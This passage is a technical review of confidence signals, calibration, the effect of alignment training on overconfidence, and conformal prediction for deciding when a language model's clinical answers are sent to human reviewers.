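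Tang and Chen added a component, close to a probe, that reads the activations at each listed option and returns a probability for it. Compared with the model that wrote out its answers, it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.26 to 0.08 on image classification and from 0.30 to 0.01 on chest X-ray findings. They also retrained a small part of the underlying model and gave it more detailed labels, so the component may not account for all of the improvement. On classification, the new probabilities were better calibrated but separated right decisions from wrong ones no better than the old ones did.

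### What commercial interfaces return

| Signal | Extra cost per case | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | none | token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | a few tokens, or one short call | text |
| Probability that the answer is true | one short call | token probabilities |
| Agreement, semantic entropy | usually 5–20 full answers | text |
| Probe | almost none | internal activations |

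OpenAI's interface returns token probabilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but not for OpenAI's reasoning models. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) therefore left the reasoning models out of part of their experiments in *Knowing When to Abstain*, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could record only stated confidence for GPT-5. A hospital that uses GPT-5 through this interface can choose between stated confidence and repeated sampling. Both methods also work with Anthropic's and Google's models, because they use only the model's text output. Probes are practical only for models whose weights the hospital can download.

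### How the signals compare on clinical tasks

Stated confidence looked almost useless for sorting cases in a 2025 study. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 questions based on medical licensing exams. GPT-4o averaged 64.4% confidence when right and 59.0% when wrong, a gap of 5.4 points. Only Llama-3-70B had a wider gap, at 5.9 points, and Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when wrong. If GPT-4o's confidence scores for right and wrong answers each followed a bell curve with the reported spread, its AUROC would be about 0.60.

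Testoni and Calixto made the broadest comparison of signals, using 1,810 exam questions from 11 specialties and ten open-weight models. The models wrote free-form answers that ended by choosing an option. To compute semantic entropy, they grouped ten sampled answers by the option chosen, and this signal gave the best results overall. Two reasoning models scored as follows on the six more common specialties:

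| Signal | DeepSeek-R1-70B: AUROC | ECE | s1.1-32B: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Features of the reasoning | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.07 |

The "features of the reasoning" are the length of the reasoning text and the number of self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in it. Testoni and Calixto fitted a simple regression to these three counts, using 40% of the dataset's questions as labeled examples. The regression needs only one answer per case, so it is an alternative that takes little computation where the reasoning is visible. It helped s1.1-32B little on the less common specialties.

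Semantic entropy was less dependable for GPT-4.1, a stronger commercial model. The AUROC was 0.90 in cardiology but about 0.75 in neurology, gastroenterology and obstetrics, which is lower than some small open models reached. Llama-3.2-3B had the highest AUROC of the models compared, though it got only about half of the questions right in most of the more common specialties. Many of a weak model's errors are guesses that vary from sample to sample, while a strong model may more often repeat the same error. GPT-4.1's figures for each specialty are rough because, given its accuracy, each is based on perhaps 6 to 25 wrong answers.

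Results were less encouraging on real patient records. Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, had GPT-4o review 626 medications taken by 92 emergency patients. The model first looked for a published criterion that might justify stopping each drug, then decided whether the criterion applied to the patient. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Depending on the share of cases deferred, F1 for the second step ranged from 0.58 to 0.69 with stated confidence, and from 0.62 to 0.73 with five samples whose votes were weighted by stated confidence. Sampling did better, but the recommendations left after deferral were mediocre even at the highest F1.

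Socrates and colleagues blame overconfidence and note that the sampled confidence never fell below 54.5%. This minimum is weak evidence of overconfidence, because the winning side of a weighted yes-or-no vote always has more than half the weight. The small gain in F1 is a better reason to doubt the scores.

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, which answered simulated patient questions about 200 radiology reports and rated their own confidence from 1 to 10. Another model graded the 12,000 answers, and radiologists checked a tenth of the grades. Of the 146 answers with the worst grade, meaning a clinically significant error, 129 (88.4%) had a confidence rating of 8 or higher.

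The models were confident in nearly all their answers, so that figure doesn't mean they were especially confident in their worst mistakes. The error rates that Shin and colleagues report imply that about 97% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers had confidence scores of 8 or higher, as did practically all of GPT-4o mini's and Grok's. The correlation between confidence and quality was at most 0.124. Claude's rare low scores were of some use, since sending the roughly 3% of its answers that scored below 8 to a human would have caught 10 of its 26 worst errors. The same threshold would have caught none of Grok's seven.

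### When clinical information is missing

A useful confidence score should fall when the notes lack something the decision depends on. In the deprescribing study, ambiguous or missing information accounted for 39.3% of the GPT-4o errors that physicians reviewed. In one case, the model recommended stopping a thiazide, a drug that can disturb the body's salt balance, without current electrolyte values. It relied on the patient's history of kidney disease, which was not one of the criteria.

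Machcha and colleagues tested whether models become less certain when a medical exam question lacks the details needed to answer it, using GPT-4.1-mini to find and delete those details. They measured uncertainty by how many options a model had to keep for the set to include the right answer 90% of the time. Deleting the details raised uncertainty less than adding an "abstain" option to the intact question did. They conclude that an explicit way to abstain matters more than the missing information. Part of the abstain option's effect could be mechanical, since an extra option takes some of the probability and can itself enter the set. The small response to the deletions is more troubling, because a system that sends only low-confidence cases to humans would then accept many answers that the notes no longer support. Showing the models worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning made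 little difference to how often they abstained.

In the first of two other tests on 500 questions, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings that clinical details might be missing, without removing any details. Confidence barely changed, which they count as a failure to recognize uncertainty. But accuracy barely changed either (GPT-5 stayed between 82% and 84%), so lower confidence would not have been better calibrated.

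They then replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer." GPT-5 chose that option in only 19.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. But GPT-5's average confidence fell from 0.81 on the original questions to 0.69, and it gave a wrong answer with confidence above 0.8 in 18.6% of cases, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would therefore have sent about three-quarters of GPT-5's wrong answers to a human, but less than a third of GPT-4o's. The test only approximates an incomplete chart, because the patient's details were all still there and a model could know the answer without finding it on the list.

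### Passing hard questions to a larger model

A clinic could try to save specialists' time by sending low-confidence cases to a larger model first, and to a person only if that model is also unsure. Fanconi and van der Schaar tested the first step using Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger model estimated the probability that the smaller model's answer was true. When the estimate was low, the larger model was more likely to answer the question itself.

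The study compared the chain's accuracy gain per unit of cost with that of sending questions to the second model at random. The chain did 118% better on easy school science questions and 38% better on harder ones. On two sets of medical exam questions the differences were +6% and −4%, each with a standard error of 9 or 10 points, so the confidence signal produced no measurable saving there. In a separate simulation that added a human expert and adjusted the thresholds over time, the chain outperformed either model alone on one of the medical sets. Both models are very small by 2026 standards, and a stronger pair's confidence might better predict which medical questions it can answer.

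### Newer models

Newer models' stated confidence matches their accuracy better than older models' does. Boie et al. and Tahermazandarani et al. both tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on questions from MedMCQA, a collection drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, and found similar improvements.

| | Boie and colleagues: accuracy | ECE | Tahermazandarani and colleagues: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
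| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 78.4% | 0.119 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 82.8% | 0.040 |

In Boie and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.060. Gemini 2.5 had an ECE of 0.094, despite being more accurate than Claude. The average ECE across models ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of this variation is noise, because each specialty had only 100 questions. With that many questions, even a perfectly calibrated model that was right 90% of the time and always stated 90% confidence would have an ECE of about 0.024.

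Boie and colleagues report no measure of ranking, but Tahermazandarani and colleagues' figures partly substitute for one. On the original questions, about five-sixths of GPT-4o's errors had a stated confidence of at least 0.8, compared with about one-fifth of GPT-5's. Deferring answers below 0.8 would therefore catch most of GPT-5's errors, but it is unclear how many correct answers would also be deferred.

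Researchers who have compared confidence signals on the same clinical task agree that repeated sampling separates right answers from wrong ones better than a single reply does. Testoni and Calixto found this on exam questions, and Socrates and colleagues found a small advantage on patient records. The newest commercial models they tested were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The evidence for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers only stated confidence on exam questions, and none of these studies included the leading models of late 2026.

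## What alignment training does to confidence

According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, base models, which have only learned to predict text, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but reinforcement learning from human feedback worsens their calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave an early account of this effect.

GPT-4 is only one model, but in 2026 two research groups compared several base models with their aligned versions, which outsiders can do when a developer releases both. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a collection of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They used the token probabilities of the four answer letters as confidence scores. The results below are averages over the six models.

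| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Aligned model, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Aligned model, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

The chat format is the set of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's replies. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all six models, from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B. These figures cover the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one, so they are not comparable with most other ECE figures. The study reports no AUROC, so it doesn't show whether ranking also got worse.

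### The same threshold before and after alignment

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted how many wrong answers cleared a fixed confidence threshold. They put 22,267 short factual questions, many about obscure people and works, to five pairs of base and aligned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and set the threshold at 0.95. One aligned model, Qwen3-8B, wrongly placed the Battle of Waterloo in France with a confidence of 0.989.

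Their main result is that alignment multiplied such confident errors by 10 to 35. That figure combines a change in how often confident answers are wrong with a large increase in how often the models clear the confidence threshold. If cases below the threshold are sent to humans, the two can be measured separately, as the error rate on the cases the model answers and the share of cases it answers.

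| Model | Base: accepted | Wrong among accepted | Aligned: accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 3.9% | 5,499 | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 2.6% | 6,908 | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,444 | 2.6% | 5,592 | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 | 3.2% | 5,326 | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 3.7% | 8,788 | 23.5% |

Suppose an operator sets the threshold using the Mistral-7B base model and later switches to the aligned version. Coverage rises from 11% to 25%, so fewer cases need a person, but 3,024 more accepted answers bring 1,269 more errors, about 42% of the increase. An operator who looked only at coverage could mistake this for an improvement.

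Scoring mistakes explain little of the increase in confident errors. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed that 493 of the answers were false. Lower accuracy explains only a little more. The aligned Mistral-7B answered 41.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 52.3% for the base model, so it gave 22% more wrong answers in total but fourteen times as many confident ones.

The exact figures are uncertain because an appendix to the same study gives different counts for the same models, but both sets show a large rise in the error rate among accepted answers after alignment. In the appendix, the Mistral-7B base model has 5,935 answers above the threshold, of which 1.1% are wrong, and the aligned model has 10,603, of which 15.4% are wrong. Accuracy also rises with alignment in the appendix, from about 36% to 48%, instead of falling. The appendix counts for the aligned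 model are identical to those the study reports elsewhere for that model after a further round of preference training, so a labeling error may partly explain the discrepancy.

### A stale threshold or a worse ranking?

After alignment training, the old confidence threshold for sending cases to humans may be too low, in which case raising it is enough. But if the model's confidence scores have become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, no change to the threshold will fix the problem.

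In the table, 45% of the aligned Mistral-7B's right answers and 10.5% of its wrong ones score above 0.95, compared with 20% and 0.9% for the base model. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width (after a suitable rescaling), each pair of percentages gives a rough estimate of AUROC. After alignment, the estimate falls from 0.86 to 0.79 for Mistral-7B, from 0.89 to 0.84 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.88 to 0.85 for Qwen3-14B. It rises slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.85 to 0.88, and for Mistral-Nemo-12B, from 0.84 to 0.86. So in two of the five families, a stale threshold could account for nearly all of the damage.

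For Mistral-7B, resetting the threshold would only partly reverse the rise in the error rate among accepted answers from 3.9% to 24.8%. By the same estimate, a threshold strict enough to bring the aligned model back to the base model's 2,475 accepted answers would still leave about 16% of them wrong, which undoes a little under half of the rise. Most of the rest comes from the aligned model's worse ranking of answers by confidence, and some from its lower accuracy.

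Huang and colleagues ran a direct test of stricter thresholds that supports this estimate. They kept only the highest-scoring 70% of the answers that had already cleared 0.95. In Mistral-7B, the error rate fell from 25.4% to 20.9%, and in Qwen3-8B from 26.2% to 18.0%. The bell curves predict about 20% and 19%. (The appendix counts would imply higher AUROCs throughout, with a fall from 0.99 to 0.93 for Mistral-7B and from 0.99 to 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B. How much ranking ability each family loses therefore depends on which counts are right.)

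In the study, semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for aligned ones, which is close to chance. Huang and colleagues don't state outright which questions the 0.51 covers, but it probably describes only answers that had already cleared 0.95. It appears in a passage about resampling those answers, and a related test of agreement between samples, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516, was limited to them. If the 0.51 has the same limit, repeated sampling is a poor second check on answers that have already passed a token-probability gate, because the aligned models mostly repeat these errors. Mistral-7B repeated 68% of its confident errors when sampled again, and Qwen3-8B repeated 72%.

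Semantic entropy can still work on aligned models. In Testoni and Calixto's test on whole sets of medical exam questions, it ranked answers well for two reasoning models, both post-trained.

Older evidence also suggests that much of the ranking remains after alignment. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 aligned models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The models' token probabilities were generally overconfident, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. More accurate models did rank better, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. Falcon 7B, the weakest model, had an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing, while Llama 3 70B reached 0.82 and GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate, 0.86. The study included no base models, so alignment may still have lowered these AUROCs.

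Plaut and colleagues also reset the threshold using 20 labeled questions. Abstaining below the new threshold raised the models' scores when a wrong answer lost one or two points and a right answer earned one. Those penalties correspond to thresholds of 0.5 and 0.67 on a calibrated score, which are far more lenient than most clinical uses would allow. Twenty cases are too few to show that a gate meets a strict error limit. If 14% of the answers a gate accepts are wrong, there is still about a 5% chance that 20 accepted answers will contain no mistakes.

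### Which stage of training changes confidence

Post-training has several stages, and some developers publish the model after each one. Huang and colleagues tested the stages of Tülu 3, which starts from the Llama-3.1-8B base model. At a threshold of 0.95, the gate changed as follows.

| Stage completed | Coverage | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| Instruction tuning | 14.4% | 8.0% |
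| Preference training | 24.1% | 11.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 28.4% | 13.5% |

Every stage of training raised both numbers. Answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so changes in length don't explain the increases. Instruction tuning alone nearly doubled the error rate before any training on human preferences, so preference training can't be the only cause.

Length does matter in a second family, built on Mistral-7B. Instruction tuning cut that model's confident errors from 186 to 13, but it also made the model answer in full sentences of about 11 tokens. Words such as "the" and "official" often have probabilities well below 0.95, and they lowered the average for right and wrong answers alike, so the drop overstates the improvement. Preference training then raised the number of confident errors to 655. An operator who changes models should expect a token-probability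 gate to be affected by the new model's writing style as well as its knowledge.

The chat format has a separate effect, and the two 2026 studies differ on its size. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' multiple-choice test, it accounts for only 0.027 of the 0.158 rise in ECE. It mattered more in Huang and colleagues' test, where the models wrote out their answers. In this comparison, the Mistral-7B base model made 63 confident errors, while the aligned version made 1,630 with the chat format and 864 without it. The Llama-3-8B base model made 18, and its aligned version made 637 with the chat format and 108 without it.

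Huang and colleagues' counts support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the changed weights explain most of the overconfidence. Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase in overconfident errors in Mistral-7B, two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama-3-8B, although the aligned models still made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors as the base models. The comparison is also slightly flawed because the base models' prompt included two worked examples that the aligned models' plain prompt lacked.

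Training can also change *when* a confidence score is useful. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) further trained three versions of an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters on math problems. The first version learned to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions. The second learned by reinforcement learning from whether its final answers were right. The third used *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes its own solutions and a stronger model corrects them token by token.

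Li and colleagues first measured confidence before the model had written anything, to see whether it predicted which problems the model would solve. The original model's AUROC was 0.594. Distillation raised it to 0.644, imitation lowered it to 0.526, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.320. An AUROC below 0.5 means that confidence tends to be higher on the problems the model fails, so a system that sent low-confidence problems to people would tend to send the ones the model could solve.

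The pattern changed once the solutions were complete. The researchers sampled many solutions to each problem, kept the 10% with the highest confidence, and took a vote among those. Compared with a vote among all the solutions, this raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the model trained by reinforcement learning and lowered it by about five points for the other two versions. The test is only indirect evidence about deferral, because it compares solutions to the same problem, whereas a gate has to compare different cases. Still, the result is a reason not to route cases to a reasoning model by its confidence at the start.

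On-policy distillation carries a different risk. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes distilled models that report maximum confidence for every answer, right or wrong, so a gate cannot use their reported confidence to choose which cases to send to a human.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Software that asks a model to check its answer usually does so in the same conversation, right after the model answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this inflates the model's confidence score. They presented the same answer once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message, and each time asked the model how likely the answer was to be right.

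All six open-weight models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability they assigned to the answer being true, 18 points for a stated percentage, and 27 points for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers.

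The models judged all four options of each question in this way, one at a time. At most one could be right, so the four confidences should have added up to about 100%. Their sum was 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, depending on the method, and 135% to 243% when they came from the user. Because the test presented all four options as the model's own, most of these "own" answers were ones the model would not have chosen. The effect also appeared on questions without listed options, but its size varied, and in Qwen3-30B it nearly disappeared on school math problems.

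The finding suggests a simple repair, putting the model's answer into a user message before asking for a confidence score. This needs one short extra call and no access to the model's internals, so it works with commercial models. On MMLU, it lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the researchers asked for the score.

The benefit for a gate is less certain. Confidence generally fell for right and wrong answers alike, and if it falls equally for both, their ranking stays the same. However, the models gave one group of wrong answers almost no confidence when they came from the user and up to 60% when they appeared as the models' own. Reframing would move those answers down the ranking, although the study doesn't report how much AUROC would change.

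Neither stated confidence nor token probabilities are reliably better calibrated, so an operator has to compare them on the task at hand. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that aligned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues themselves found the opposite, with an average ECE of 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.22 for token probabilities. Much of that gap probably comes from the study's design, because the probabilities of four answer letters can't add up to more than 100%, while four separately stated percentages can.

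### Why training would inflate confidence

Researchers have proposed three main causes, each located at a different point in training.

*Reward models can favor confident answers.* In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict which reply people will prefer. The language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often score confident replies higher whether or not they are right. Suppose two replies recommend the same wrong dose, and one of them adds that the dose should be checked. If the reward model prefers the reply without the caution, training teaches the language model to omit the caution but does not correct the dose.

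Preference training can concentrate probability on one answer. Xiao and colleagues (2025) attribute this to what they call preference collapse, in which the model learns to ignore alternatives that could be correct. Suppose 70% of raters prefer one answer to a question and 30% prefer another. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would preserve that disagreement, but training that only rewards choosing the more popular answer can push its probability close to 1.

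Huang and colleagues show how this can happen in *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common method that does without a separate reward model. It uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Let Δ be how far training has widened the gap between their log-probabilities, β a positive constant, and σ the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes

loss = −ln σ(βΔ)

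and the slope of this loss is −β × σ(−βΔ). At the start, when βΔ is 0, σ(−βΔ) is 0.5. When βΔ reaches 3, it has fallen to 0.05, but it never reaches zero. Training can therefore always lower the loss by widening the gap further, even on a fact the model never learned. For such a fact the model has no knowledge to draw on, and it can satisfy the objective simply by making one answer much more probable.

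This argument predicts the direction of the pressure but not its strength, which depends on how long training lasts. In Qwen3-8B, further preference training did not make the gap between the two leading answers grow uncontrollably. The argument also does not cover instruction tuning, which had already raised the error rate in Tülu 3.

*Grading can reward guessing.* Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so developers who train for benchmark scores end up with models that guess. This explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it explains less about the model's probabilities, since a model could guess and still give its guess a low probability. The last stage of Tülu 3's training fits this account.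 The reward depended only on whether an answer passed a check, and confident errors rose from 621 to 852.

These causes can act together, and no study here measures how much each contributes. The stage-by-stage results suggest that changing only one would leave some of the overconfidence.

### Repairs made during training

If DPO never stops widening the gap, one remedy is to stop it at a set point. Huang and colleagues replace βΔ in the loss with the smaller of βΔ and a limit:

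limit = M₀ × exp(−γ × H ÷ ln V)

Here H is the entropy of the original model's first token, which measures how unsure the model was. V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and M₀ and γ are constants. With M₀ = 3.8 and γ = 1, the limit is 3.8 where the original model was certain and 1.4 where it was as unsure as possible. Widening the gap beyond the limit does not change the loss, so training does not push it further. Training can still make the model confident about things it already knew, but it has less room to raise confidence elsewhere.

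The study reports up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO, based on a stress test in which Mistral-7B went through the same 3,000 preference pairs ten times. After eight passes, ordinary DPO had raised the number of confident errors to 2,409 and lowered accuracy to 43.8%, while the limited version had 1,559 confident errors and 47.6% accuracy. After a single pass, ordinary DPO had 1,630 confident errors and the limited version had 1,591, a reduction of 2.4%. Of the answers the gate accepted, 15.4% were wrong with ordinary DPO and 15.0% with the limit.

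The model had 1,615 confident errors before this training began. The limit therefore prevented further damage but undid very little of the damage from earlier post-training. A developer could use the limit from the start of preference training, but a hospital with a finished model would gain little from it.

Other methods retrain a finished model to spread its probabilities more widely. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train the model to keep fitting the right answers in its training data, while adjustments to the loss push its predictions toward higher entropy. They compared their method with temperature scaling, which corrects the scores after training, and with a fine-tuning method that Xiao and colleagues designed to restore calibration. In the main test, they applied each method using general question-and-answer data, then tested the results on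 multiple-choice questions, some of them medical. The ECEs were as follows:

| Model | No repair | Temperature scaling | Xiao and colleagues' method | Jin and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 |

Temperature scaling made two of the four models worse, because a correction fitted to one kind of question can be wrong for another. When Jin and colleagues fitted it to the same kind of question as in the test, it lowered Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B's ECE to 0.022, compared with 0.175 for their own method. Temperature scaling also takes little compute, so it may be a better choice than retraining for an operator who has labeled cases from the actual task, but one who expects the mix of cases to change has more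 reason to consider a method like theirs.

In the study's best-looking result, Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.082, but its accuracy also fell, from 59.8% to 51.6%. The gate in a deferral system would therefore have about eight more wrong answers to catch per 100. The study doesn't report whether the new scores rank answers better, so the effect on a gate is unknown.

A third approach rewards a model according to its own confidence. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues had a model write ten solutions to each problem. For each solution, they measured the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at each position in the final answer, and averaged those gaps. They treated solutions with larger average gaps as preferred, without human labels.

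Rewarding confidence depends on a model's confident reasoning being right more often than its less confident reasoning. Where the model is confidently wrong, this method would reinforce the error. The assumption held well enough in some of the tests. On common-sense questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Phi-2, a small model, fell from 0.251 to 0.196, and its accuracy rose from 54% to 61%. On two sets of math problems, one model's ECE fell slightly and another's rose slightly. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model raised ECE in all four of those math comparisons, in one case from 0.429 to 0.512.

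Some evidence suggests that repairs can recover information about correctness that alignment hides. *BaseCal* (2026) corrects an aligned model's confidence using signals from its base version, without changing the aligned model. A simple linear projection substantially reduced overconfidence, which suggests that post-training does not erase all of the information. Huang and colleagues found something similar with a probe on one of Mistral-7B's last layers. Among high-confidence answers, the probe separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.81 before the ten passes of DPO and 0.80 afterwards. Both approaches need access to a model's weights, and *BaseCal* also needs the base version.

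### The missing measurements for frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and all of Huang and colleagues' models have fewer than 15 billion. No study discussed here measures a leading commercial model of 2026 before and after post-training. The GPT-4 report gives calibration results, but the nine later developer reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed do not. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

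Results for small models may not carry over to stronger ones. Plaut and colleagues' correlation suggests that stronger aligned models rank their answers better, and GPT-5's stated confidence on medical exam questions is closer to its accuracy than GPT-4o's, but GPT-5.2 still shows extra confidence in its own answers. Outsiders can measure how well an aligned commercial model's scores work on their own cases, but they can't tell how post-training changed those scores unless the developer releases the base model or publishes the comparison. An operator setting a threshold needs the measurement on their own cases, and has to repeat it whenever the developer updates the model.

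## Conformal prediction and other guarantees on accepted answers

When an operator uses a few hundred of their own labeled cases to set a confidence threshold, the error rate can stay within a limit on those cases but exceed it on the next few hundred. *Conformal prediction* uses labeled cases to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Related methods directly limit the error rate among accepted answers. All of these methods work with any confidence score, even a badly calibrated one, but if the score ranks answers poorly, the operator can accept few of them.

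### Building an answer set from 99 labeled cases

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual version, *split conformal prediction*. Suppose a model gives each possible drug a probability, and a clinic has 99 past cases with known right answers.

1. Score each labeled case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right drug. If that drug got 0.70, the score is 0.30. A high score marks a case the model handled badly.
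2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of labeled cases and α is the error allowance. For 99 cases and an allowance of 10%, that is 100 × 0.9, or the 90th smallest score. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new case, put every drug with a score of at most 0.85 into the set. This means every drug with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model assigns a probability of 0.80 to amoxicillin, 0.12 to azithromycin and 0.08 to a third drug, the prediction set contains only amoxicillin. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, it contains all three.

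If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when all 100 scores are sorted. In 90 of those positions it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the right answer with a probability of 90%. Statisticians call this assumption *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives both the lower limit on this probability and an upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The upper limit here is 91%, so the sets are not much larger than they need to be.

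Papers on conformal prediction call this rate "coverage", which is unrelated to the share of cases a gate accepts. Below, *set coverage* means the share of sets that contain the right answer.

The 90% is an average over all the samples of 99 labeled cases the clinic might have drawn. Long-run set coverage varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so 86% would not be unusual. With 999 labeled cases, the standard deviation would be about 1 point.

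### Why 90% set coverage is not 90% accuracy on accepted cases

The simplest rule based on these sets accepts a case when its set contains exactly one answer and defers it otherwise. Machcha and colleagues found that conformal prediction was generally robust for spotting overconfident answers to medical exam questions, but that neither larger models nor instruction tuning consistently improved abstention.

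Suppose 1,000 new cases produce 600 single-answer sets and 400 larger ones. Larger sets have more chances to include the right answer, so say 98% of them do, or 392. If coverage across all the sets is 90%, then 900 contain the right answer, and 508 of those are single answers. The gate therefore accepts 600 cases with an error rate of about 15%, even though the sets meet the 90% guarantee.

There is a crude limit on how bad this can get. Wrong single answers can make up at most a share α of all cases, so

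error rate among single answers ≤ α ÷ (share of cases with a single answer)

which is 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or 17%, in the example. A clinic that wanted at most 5% would need an α of 0.03, but a smaller α makes the sets larger and leaves fewer single answers. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds sets that more often hold one answer, and it can often cut the share that don't by something like 20%. This tightens the crude limit. It may not lower the actual error rate, because the additional single answers come from cases where the model was less sure.

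A conformal guarantee that holds on average can fail for the cases that a rule selects, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats as a problem of selective inference. The remedy is to compute the quantile only from labeled cases that the same rule would have selected. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines the resulting guarantee for general selection rules. This remedy can conflict with a gate that accepts only prediction sets containing one answer, because the stricter quantile can add a second answer to a set the gate has already accepted.

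### Limiting the error rate directly

Methods that limit errors without building sets may limit either the probability that a model answers *and* is wrong or the probability that it is wrong *given* that it answers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these two probabilities, which are easy to confuse. If accepted wrong answers make up 5% of all cases and the gate accepts 20% of cases, a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also aims to limit the error rate among the answers given, or selective risk.

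*Conformal risk control* limits an average loss. Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on n labeled cases at threshold λ, where each loss lies between 0 and 1. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, state the condition as

(n ÷ (n + 1)) × R̂(λ) + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 cases and an α of 10%, the method allows nine errors, because it in effect counts the next case as an error in advance, and (9 + 1) ÷ 100 = 0.10. It requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Accepted wrong answers as a share of *all* cases qualify, since a stricter threshold can remove accepted answers but not add them. Selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can rise if a stricter threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

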